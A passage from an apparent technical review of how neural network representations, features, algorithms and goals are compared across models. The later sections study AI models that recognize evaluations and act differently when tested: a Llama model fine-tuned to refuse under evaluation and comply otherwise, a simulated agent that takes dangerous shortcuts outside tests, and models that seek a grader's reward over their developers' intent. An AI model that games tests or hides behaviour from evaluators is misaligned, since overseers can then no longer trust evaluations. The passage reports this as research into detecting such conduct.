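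The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their features for the small language model Pythia 160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, which had a larger dictionary. Even with nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. For example, one dictionary had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in the other responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

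This affects any comparison of two networks through separate dictionaries. If 42% of features match between two dictionaries of the same network, a 40% match between different networks is hardly evidence that they differ, so we need a baseline, as with similarity scores. A crosscoder avoids matching two lists, but its results also vary between runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their dedicated crosscoder five times on Llama and Qwen, varying the starting weights or the number of reserved places. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in every run and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Narrower features, such as one for the status of Hong Kong, appeared in only two or three.

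A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations well without learning repeatable features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples of a model's activations with one trained on 500 million. A BatchTopK dictionary trained on 5 million reconstructed the activations almost as well as the full-data dictionary, but only 2% of its features matched that dictionary's features under Paulo and Belrose's criterion. With 50 million, 29% matched.

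### What the unstable features have in common

The most detailed study of this problem suggests that the disagreement is less serious than it looks. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of the language model GPT-2, each with different starting weights. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were more often about surface details, such as capital letters or fragments of words.

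Two dictionaries can also contain different features while spanning the same part of the activation space. Suppose one dictionary has features at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has them at (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). The features in each dictionary are perpendicular, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine similarity between features from different dictionaries is 0.67, so no pair passes the usual cut-off of 0.7.

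Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, where the unstable features of one dictionary spanned much the same subspace as those of another. In artificial data where 20 of 100 known features lay in a common plane, features from that plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the others reappeared almost always. The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker, because the subspace of unstable features had an effective dimension of around 60% of the layer's, and two subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal anyway.

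Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the strongest case that networks have definite features that dictionary learning could find. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features from a list of M, that the features can be read back from the activations, and that the inputs include a rich enough variety of every combination of K features. They prove that any shorter list that describes every activation exactly must use at least 2K features for some activations. For example, if 1,000 features are enough to describe every text using at most 5 at a time, then a list of 999 would need at least 10 for some text. Any other list of 1,000 that used at most 5 at a time would have to contain the same features.

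The theorem doesn't show that real networks satisfy these assumptions, but Peng and colleagues could test the theory's predictions. Small dictionaries should find the most common features, and larger ones should keep them while adding rarer ones. In two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, whereas principal components mostly shared none.

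These results conflict less with Paulo and Belrose's than the percentages make it seem. Peng and colleagues mostly looked for the features of a small dictionary in larger ones, which offer more candidates, and required a match only in the direction that rebuilds a feature. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between smaller dictionaries. Both sets of results are consistent with dictionaries sharing a core of common features and differing in the rest.

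### Does a shared feature belong to the networks or to the method?

Repeatability alone can't show whether two networks share a feature or only one has it, because a method can make the same mistake every time. In comparisons by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues, dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty were the most repeatable. Yet the same penalty produced most of the false chat-only features in crosscoders, and Minder and colleagues saw similar errors in L1 crosscoders trained by other researchers.

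A better test is to look for the features in a network that has learned nothing. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, so the trained model's stable features must owe a lot to what it learned. Automatic descriptions of the random model's features could still score well, so a convincing description is not evidence that a feature is real. Steering provides a different kind of evidence, by showing that a direction affects what the model writes. On balance, the common, stable features probably belong to the networks, while the boundaries between rarer ones depend heavily on the method.

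But most of this evidence comes from several dictionaries of one network, and there is much less evidence on whether different networks have the same features. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues, who found that the spaces spanned by features are similar across language models, a weaker result than finding the same individual features. Crosscoders can cover more than two networks, and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses them to follow features through successive snapshots of a model's training. Because these snapshots all come from one model, a feature they share may not appear in unrelated networks.

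Whether a feature counts as exclusive depends on which networks are compared, just as a network's nearest neighbour does. The Communist Party feature is exclusive to Qwen3-8B in the comparison with Llama, but DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek made by further training a Qwen3 model, has a similar feature. If we compared Qwen3-8B with that model instead, the feature would probably count as shared.

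## If two networks behave alike, are they alike inside?

Comparing features requires access to both networks' activations. This access would matter less if a network's behaviour determined what happens inside it. Several theorems show that behaviour does determine much of what happens inside, provided that the two networks behave in exactly the same way.

### What identical outputs determine

Most classifiers and language models end with the same calculation. The last hidden layer turns an input x into a list of M numbers, f(x). Each possible output y (a class, or a fragment of text) has its own list of M numbers, g(y). The dot product f(x)·g(y) is the score of y, and a rule called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

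p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, review a theorem about models of this kind. If two of them have the same output probabilities for every input, their representations f and f′ satisfy f(x) = Af′(x), where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for all inputs. The representations can therefore differ only by a linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch.

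The proof needs only one step. If we pick a reference output y₀ and divide p(y|x) by p(y₀|x), the sums cancel, which leaves

log [p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Suppose M is 2, the reference output is "lorry", and g(y) − g(y₀) is (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". If a picture's log-odds relative to "lorry" are 2 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", then f(x) has to be (2, 3). If the second network gives the same log-odds but its differences are (2, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", then f′(x) has to be (1, 3). For every picture, f′(x) has half the first coordinate of f(x) and the same second coordinate, so stretching one axis turns one representation into the other.

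The theorem's diversity condition requires the differences g(y) − g(y₀) to span all M dimensions, and the corresponding differences between inputs to do the same. If the differences for "cat" and "dog" were (1, 0) and (2, 0), the second coordinate of f(x) would never affect the output and could contain anything. Language models should meet the condition easily. GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 text fragments, far more than its last layer has dimensions. But the theorem covers only the last layer, and Nielsen and colleagues describe extending it to earlier layers as an open problem.

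For some simpler networks, behaviour determines even the weights. Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, studied networks whose units apply tanh, a smooth function whose values lie between −1 and 1. They proved that a network's outputs for all possible inputs determine its number of layers and units and all its weights, except that reordering the units, or reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit, leaves the outputs unchanged. The sign reversal has no effect because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). (In 1992, Héctor Sussmann had proved a version for networks with one hidden layer.) The theorem excludes some special cases, such as networks in which two units have identical incoming weights. The output then depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights, so we can't recover each one.

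ReLU, the rule that replaces negative totals with zero, has a different symmetry. We can double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones without changing the output. In *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) considered designs with a single output and layers that never get wider. They proved that every such design has at least one network whose function determines its weights, up to reordering and rescaling of the units.

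Their proof recovers the weights from creases in the function. A first-layer unit with weights 2 and −1 switches on at the line 2x₁ = x₂, which creates a crease there in the network's output. The angle of the crease gives the ratio of the weights. Creases from later layers bend where they cross creases from earlier ones, which helps identify the layer each crease came from.

This result guarantees only that one such network exists for each design. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) points out that other networks have further symmetries, and that randomly chosen weights will produce such networks with some probability. For example, suppose a second-layer unit's incoming weights and shift are all negative. It receives only zeros and positive numbers, so it always produces zero, and its outgoing weights can take any values without changing the network's output. The paper shows that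 one can often recover the weights in practice when a network has no such extra symmetries.

The theorems also apply only to comparisons between networks of the same general kind. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) proves that, for any recurrent network and any chosen number of steps, there is a feed-forward network (one without feedback loops) with the same input–output behaviour over those steps. No behavioural test within those steps can tell the two apart. But in an example with a small recurrent network, recording a single internal unit was enough to distinguish them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

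### Almost identical outputs

Separately trained networks never have exactly equal outputs, so in practice we need to know whether nearly equal outputs imply nearly equal representations. With KL divergence as the measure of "nearly", they don't. Suppose two networks place four kinds of picture at these positions in a last layer of two units:

| | Cat | Dog | Lorry | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
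| Second network | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |

In each network, let g(y) have length ρ and point in the same direction as the pictures of class y. For a picture of a cat, the first network's scores are ρ for "cat", 0 for "dog" and "bus", and −ρ for "lorry". The second network's scores are the same, except that those for "dog" and "lorry" are swapped.

With ρ = 3, both networks give "cat" a probability of 91%. The first gives "dog" 4.5% and "lorry" 0.2%, and the second swaps those two figures. The KL divergence between their outputs is 0.13. With ρ = 10, both give "cat" more than 99.99%, and the divergence falls to 0.0005. By symmetry, the figures are the same for the other three classes. As ρ grows, the outputs become practically identical.

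The representations haven't changed, though, and no linear map turns the first network's into the second's. The first network places cats and lorries at opposite points, and a linear map would keep them opposite, but the second network places them at right angles. The average canonical correlation is 0.5 for every value of ρ.

Nielsen and colleagues proved that whenever there are more outputs than representation dimensions, the KL divergence between two networks' output distributions can be made as small as one likes while their representations stay fixed and linearly unrelated. In their simulated pair, raising the parameter ρ from 3 to 18 lowered the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. Two classifiers can therefore both be arbitrarily close to a perfect training score and still have very different last layers.

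The construction works because KL divergence weights each disagreement by the probability of the output. For the picture of a cat, the first network's log-odds of "dog" against "lorry" are ρ and the second's are −ρ, so the disagreement grows with ρ. But both networks assign these outputs such low probabilities that the disagreement adds almost nothing to the divergence. The situation is similar for language models, since only a few continuations are plausible at most points in a text. Distances on the behavioural maps of language models approximate KL divergence, so a short distance doesn't guarantee similar representations there either.

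It is less clear whether ordinary training produces such pairs. Nielsen and colleagues trained image networks with a last layer of two units on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one network, but between the cars and the horses in another. The average canonical correlation was 0.55, although the networks' test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18). This is good evidence that equal performance doesn't require similar representations. However, it is not an example of the theorem, because the networks' outputs were not close (the KL divergence between them was about 1.1). Using only two dimensions for ten classes probably also made rearrangements more likely than in a normal network.

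With a different measure of distance between outputs, a small distance does guarantee that two networks are similar inside. For each output y, one lists log p(y|x) over all inputs x for both networks, divides each network's list by a measure of how much its log-odds for y vary, and takes the standard deviation of the difference between the lists. A matching calculation compares the outputs for each input. The distance is essentially the largest of these values, so an output counts fully even if both networks give it a very low probability. In the simulated pair, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence approached zero.

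Nielsen and colleagues proved that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of units in the last layer and the maximum dissimilarity is 1. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below 0.25 for a layer of two units, or below 0.0005 for a layer of 1,000. The CIFAR-10 pair, with two units, had a distance of 1.55. The calculation also requires the probabilities of all outputs but one, including the tiny ones. The theorem shows that behaviour can constrain representations, but in its present form it is too weak to establish that two large models are alike.

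The measure may still be useful in cases where the bound is not. In tests on artificial data, wider networks had more similar outputs by this measure, and more similar representations. This fits the idea that larger networks converge, though the networks tested had at most 256 units per layer.

### The same function from different hidden layers

The representations discussed so far come from the last hidden layer of a model with many possible outputs. If a network produces only a few numbers, its behaviour constrains the hidden layer much less. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out completely for linear networks with one hidden layer. Such a network multiplies the input by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden activations, then multiplies those by a matrix W₂ to get the output.

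A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output is enough to show the main results. The last two columns of this table give the distances between the hidden activations for different inputs.

| W₁ | W₂ | Output | From (1, 0) to (1, 1) | From (0, 1) to (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | (1, 1) | x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| First unit × 10, second × 0.1 | (0.1, 10) | x₁ + x₂ | 0.1 | 10 |
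| Identity | (1, −1) | x₁ − x₂ | 1 | 1 |

The first two networks give the same output for every possible input. Yet in the first network's representation, (1, 1) is equally far from the other two inputs, while in the second's it is a hundred times further from one than from the other. The first and third networks have identical representations but compute different functions. For the input (1, 1), one produces 2 and the other produces 0.

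More generally, we can multiply W₁ by any invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse on the other side. This change doesn't affect CCA. But the hidden layer can also carry information about the input that W₂ gives zero weight or cancels out, and no linear map can undo that difference. Braun and colleagues illustrated this with a network that had learned where items belong in a hierarchy. They found weights for which the items' hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant, yet the network still did the task as well as possible.

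### When the task does fix the representation

Some additional constraints remove this freedom, such as requiring the weights to have the smallest possible sum of squares. That sum is 4 for the first network in the table and about 200 for the second. The minimum for the function x₁ + x₂ is about 2.83. A network that reaches this minimum has a first hidden unit with activation 0.84(x₁ + x₂) and outgoing weight 1.19, and a second unit that is always zero.

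The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have the same answer, now have the same representation, and (1, 1) is twice as far from zero. Rotating the hidden layer doesn't change any of these distances. Braun and colleagues proved that, in general, the training data determine the whole table of similarities between inputs when the weights are the smallest possible. They proved the same for networks that minimize the squared hidden activations plus the squared weights in W₂, although the table can be different.

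Another route to a unique structure is robustness to errors in the weights. If the first weight in W₂ is wrong by 0.1, the first network's output for (1, 1) is wrong by 0.1. The second network's hidden activation there is 10 rather than 1, so its output is wrong by 1. For random errors of a suitable size in both matrices, the expected extra loss is, up to a constant, proportional to

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

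where X contains the training inputs. If these are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the total is 6 for the first network, about 300 for the second, and about 4.9 at best. The networks that best tolerate errors in their weights are therefore exactly those that minimize hidden activations and output weights together, and their similarity table is unique.

Robustness to noisy inputs doesn't determine the hidden representation. Both networks compute the same function, so if x₁ is too high by 0.1, both outputs are too high by 0.1. The expected extra loss is proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖², which is the same for both. Good performance on new data doesn't determine the representation either, since networks with many different hidden representations can reach the lowest possible error on a second dataset.

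These differences affect how we should interpret comparisons. Braun and colleagues let networks drift randomly among weights that solved the same task, and compared their hidden layers along the way. Unless a constraint fixed the similarity table, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably, even between two networks that computed the same function. They also used linear regression, a common test in neuroscience, to predict one network's hidden activations from another's. The result depended mainly on which constraints the two networks satisfied, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

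Nonlinear networks have similar freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits. They then adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants, while the predicted digit for every training image stayed the same. That test preserved only the predictions, so they also applied four changes that preserve the outputs exactly (at least on inputs like the training images) to networks from eight random starts:

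- rescaling units;
- adding units with no effect on the output;
- duplicating units and halving their outgoing weights;
- changing weights that respond only to patterns absent from the training images.

As in the linear theory, the first three changes made the networks more sensitive to errors in their weights, though duplication had a smaller effect because the errors partly averaged out. Only the fourth change made them more sensitive to noisy images. Without noise, none of the changes raised the error on new images.

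The analysis covers all possible solutions, however a network reached them. Ordinary training probably reaches a much narrower set, since starting from small weights and penalizing large ones both favour solutions with small norms. This narrowing, like Ziyin and Chuang's result on stochastic gradient descent, may help explain why separately trained networks agree as much as they do.

### The clock and the pizza

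For several years, the standard example of trained networks that reach the same answers by different methods was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small Transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Some used ordinary attention, the mechanism that determines how a Transformer combines information from different positions in its input. Others always gave both numbers equal attention. Both kinds of network learned to place the numbers around a circle, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two kinds then used different algorithms.

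On a 12-hour clock, the "clock" algorithm adds 10 and 3 by adding their angles. The number 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90, so the sum is 390 degrees. That is the same position as 30 degrees, where 1 is.

The "pizza" algorithm instead takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this midpoint is in the direction of 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre of the circle to its edge. The midpoint of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, is in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. This is harder near the centre and impossible at the centre itself, where pairs with different sums, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, have the same midpoint. Networks make up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

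The two algorithms leave different traces in the scores. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, one circle's score for a candidate answer c is

cos(w(a + b − c)) for the clock, and

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)) for the pizza.

In the pizza algorithm, the correct answer's score depends on the difference between a and b. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence with "distance irrelevance", which is near 0 if the difference explains all the variation in that score and near 1 if it explains none. It was 0.17 for a typical equal-attention network and 0.85 for a typical ordinary one. When they kept only one circle in the equal-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75%.

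McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that both are versions of one more abstract algorithm. Each circle narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that are close together on it. Suppose the right answer is 10. A circle with the numbers in their usual order might leave 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, while one on which each step adds 17 might leave 35, 52, 10, 27 and 44. Only 10 is in both groups. They named the algorithm after the Chinese remainder theorem, which combines remainders in a similar way to identify a number. They found that the number of circles grew only with the logarithm of the modulus in ordinary Transformers, equal-attention Transformers and simpler networks, as their theory predicted.

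In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) rejected the claim that the two kinds of network have different representations. They grouped the first-layer units that belong to the same circle and examined each group as a whole, including in the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variance, and the inputs formed the same filled disc, which is the pizza shape. Across 703 trained networks, units in the two kinds of network also responded most strongly to almost the same pairs of numbers.

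They explain this with a simple model in which each unit's total, before its rule applies, is

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′),

where θₐ and θ_b are the positions of the two numbers on the circle, and φ and φ′ are fixed angles that the unit has learned. If φ and φ′ are equal in every unit, the whole group depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, which gives a disc. If they vary independently, the group keeps both points separately and forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which needs four dimensions. A pure clock representation can't arise in either case. A simpler network that received the two numbers side by side did learn the torus.

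A linear projection turns the torus into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues take these results as support for universality, the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar circuits. But the projection can't be reversed, because it sends two different points on the torus, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 on a 12-hour clock, to the same point on the disc. The two representations are therefore different by the standard of the identifiability theorem, which requires an invertible map.

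A shared first-layer disc also doesn't explain why the outputs of the original clock and pizza networks differed. When Zhong and colleagues reduced each network to a single circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for some differences between a and b, while the clock network's did not depend on the difference. Researchers also continue to find networks with clock-like outputs. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 for all its modular addition networks, across every learning rule used. Such outputs don't prove that a network uses the clock algorithm, because a torus can produce them too.

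On the best current reading, clock and pizza networks start from nearly the same representation but use it differently. Whether they count as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the definition of "algorithm" includes. Even for a single network, the usual causal tests may not identify a unique algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work on small networks in which several algorithms passed these tests for the same network, and the number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size. Its own experiments suggest that this ambiguity persists in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

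*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes an algorithm that estimates whether two models share a mechanistic interpretation without producing one for either, and demonstrates it on toy networks and pretrained language models. The result describes a model's mechanism by its relation to another model's, so it doesn't reveal what the mechanism is.

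## Can comparisons reveal a network's goals?

Networks that behave alike may do so for different reasons. One model might tell the truth because its developers want it to, and another because it expects a grader to reward honesty. The difference shows only when the two reasons lead to different actions.

A goal is what a system acts to bring about across different situations. For example, a traveller whose goal is to reach the station will take a taxi or walk if the bus is cancelled. Researchers dispute whether neural networks have goals in this sense. No part of a network is labelled as its goal, and behaviour that looks goal-directed may be a memorized routine.

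### The coin and the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, training adjusts a network's weights so that its actions in some environment earn more reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network this way on CoinRun, a video game with obstacles and enemies in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the network generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles.

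"Reach the coin" and "go right" require the same moves on every training level, because the coin is always at the right-hand end. Behavioural distances on those levels therefore can't separate the two goals, whatever reference agents we use. Adding more levels of the same kind wouldn't help, but testing on a few levels with the coin somewhere else would.

Even on those levels, the results need to be checked against a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the displaced coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference, so the 59% doesn't establish that the agent was partly seeking the coin.

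Moving the coin showed that the network wasn't simply seeking it, but its behaviour still fitted other goals, such as reaching the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. The network reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, which supports the hypothesis that its goal was to go right.

However, the system also had a second component, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the component that chooses actions. The critic assigned the highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. So no single goal explained both components, even in this small system.

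Langosco and colleagues also tested a formal way to decide whether behaviour is goal-directed. They compared the probability of a path if the system is pursuing some goal with its probability if the system is following a fixed rule. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of over 99.9% that an agent that kept going to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and about 7% for one that got stuck when its starting position changed. The calculation requires a list of possible goals, which here was every accessible square of the grid, and nobody knows how to write such a list for a language model.

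More varied training made the intended goal more likely. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Some differences between goals don't affect a network's output on any input. In reinforcement learning theory, a goal is represented by a reward function R(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to each move from a state s to a state s′ through an action a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, where each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay.

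Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one can add a term to any reward function without changing which policies are best. The method, potential-based shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s) and replaces R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose an agent at the start can either leave through an exit, for a reward of 5, or go into a hall and take a coin, for a reward of 10. Taking the exit or the coin ends the game. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 2 at the start, 20 in the hall and 0 at the end of the game.

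| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to hall | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16 |
| Hall to coin | 10 | 10 + 0 − 20 = −10 |
| Start to exit | 5 | 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 |
| Total for taking the coin | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 16 − 0.9 × 10 = 7 |
| Total for leaving | 5 | 3 |

An agent that maximizes either reward function takes the coin, even though the shaped reward seems to describe an agent that likes halls and dislikes coins. Shaping lowers every total from the start by Φ(start), which is 2, so taking the coin still earns exactly 4 more than leaving. Changing the layout of the game wouldn't distinguish the two agents, since shaping preserves the best policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor.

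*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions fit various kinds of evidence, such as demonstrations of a task or choices between alternatives. Often, several still fit even with infinite data. We don't need to choose between them if they all lead to the same actions in every situation of interest.

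Shaping is harmless in this sense, but other ambiguities are not. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues give an example in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). A user prefers A to B and B to C, but an agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is available, the agent does what the user wants. When A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

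A useful distance between reward functions should therefore be zero for the shaped pair but not for the user and the agent with different second choices. Gleave and colleagues proposed one called EPIC. It first puts each reward function into a standard form that removes any shaping:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is the average over randomly chosen states S and S′ and actions A. If ρ is the correlation between the two standard forms over a chosen set of moves, the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes nothing.

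To compute EPIC, we need to be able to evaluate both reward functions on any move, including moves that are impossible in the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward function can be inaccurate on moves unlike those in its training data.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, defined a family of distances that take account of where actions actually lead. One version picks a policy, such as choosing at random, and computes the expected total reward V(s) from each state under that policy. It then replaces each reward with

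R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′),

averaged over the states that the action could lead to. In the example, V is 10 in the hall and 7 at the start, the average of 9 and 5. The three moves in the table therefore become 2, 0 and −2. With the shaped reward, V is −10 in the hall and 5 at the start, and the three moves again become 2, 0 and −2, so the distance is zero.

If the coin paid only 4, the result would be −0.7, 0 and 0.7. After scaling to unit length, this list is the opposite of the first because leaving is now the better choice. The straight-line distance between the two scaled lists is 2, the maximum.

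Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. A small distance also limits regret, the amount of reward someone can lose by optimizing the wrong function. Across 49,152 comparisons in small random environments, the distance correlated with regret at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates can be poor in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of zero, though the estimate for opposite rewards was higher, at 1.71.

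Gleave and colleagues suggest that researchers could study one learned reward function closely, then use such distances to extend some of their conclusions to others near it. The regret bound supports this. They also suggest that the larger of two clusters is more likely to be correct, because several methods produced similar results. This second suggestion is weaker, since methods that share training data can make the same mistakes.

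EPIC and STARC take reward functions as input, which is the main obstacle to applying these methods to a trained network. The coin experiment had a clear reward function, but the network pursued something else. To compare two networks' goals this way, we would first have to infer a reward function for each from its behaviour.

### Asking for preferences

One can try to get something like a reward function from a language model by asking it which outcomes it prefers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then fitted a number called a utility to each outcome. More capable models made more consistent choices, and their utilities were more similar to each other.

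If this convergence is real, it limits what comparisons can reveal about any one model's goals, just as shared representations do. But some of the apparent convergence could arise simply because models answer more consistently, since noise lowers measured similarity, as it did with single captions. If two models' underlying utilities have a correlation of 0.8, raising the reliability of each model's answers from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the measured correlation from 0.4 to 0.72 without any change in either model's preferences.

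It is also unclear how stable a model's answers are. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that models' answers to surveys of cultural values shifted substantially when only the presentation of the questions changed. A model's choice between two described outcomes also may not match what it does when it can bring one of them about.

### Tests that a model can recognize

Watching what a model does avoids relying on what it says about itself, but the model may act differently when someone is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about this under three assumptions:

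- **Finite testing.** The evaluator sees behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
- **Recognizable tests.** The model's behaviour can depend on some signal that correlates with being tested.
- **Hidden differences.** At least two possible aims lead to the same behaviour in every tested interaction but to different behaviour elsewhere.

So no test in this set can determine which of the two aims the model has. At best, the results narrow the possibilities to the aims that would lead a model to pass.

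The proof depends almost entirely on the assumption of hidden differences, since policies that agree in every tested interaction must produce the same test results. It would hold even if the model couldn't recognize tests, but recognition makes the result much more worrying. Without it, evaluators could draw their tests at random from ordinary use and would soon find any common difference, though any finite test can miss rare ones. A model that recognizes tests could behave differently in most of its ordinary use and still pass all of them.

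Santos-Grueiro also shows that if what the model sees contains I nats of information about whether it is in a test, and tests and ordinary use are equally likely, the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most √(2I). With I = 0.01, the limit is 14 percentage points. With I at 0.5 or more, the bound allows any difference. Making tests more realistic lowers I and therefore does restrict what a model can hide.

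In one simulation, two policies performed almost equally well in tests but very differently in ordinary use. The agent had to cross a grid without stepping in lava. Guardrails were always present in the tests, but only half the time in ordinary use. The first policy always avoided the lava, while the second took a dangerous shortcut when it saw few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs each, the first failed 0.009% of the tests and the second failed 0.008%. In ordinary use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second failed 48% of the time.

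Santos-Grueiro then fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output a "refuse" label when its instructions indicated an evaluation and a "comply" label when they indicated normal use. The model did this perfectly with the instructions used in training, but its ability to recognize tests depended heavily on exact wording. With reworded instructions, it gave the intended label only 16% of the time. The experiment shows that it is easy to train a model to behave differently under evaluation, but not that ordinary training produces this behavior.

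Larger models can recognize tests without any such training, as examples in the next study show. Comparisons can help monitor this. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic compared versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during training to track how behaviours related to evaluation awareness emerged.

### Changing what a model believes

Researchers can find out what a model is aiming at by changing its beliefs instead of its tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to measure reward-seeking, the tendency of a model to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. A reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

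Their method makes two copies of a model disagree about the grader:

1. Generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which describe a world where the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as the model's users, prefers the opposite.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks, and measure how much their behaviour differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference.

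Stating the preferences in a prompt would be easier, but a model may not believe them or may realize it is being tested. In one example from the paper, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote the code that users wanted. The documents also have to give the other party the opposite preference, because models tended to infer that everyone shared a preference when the documents described only one party's.

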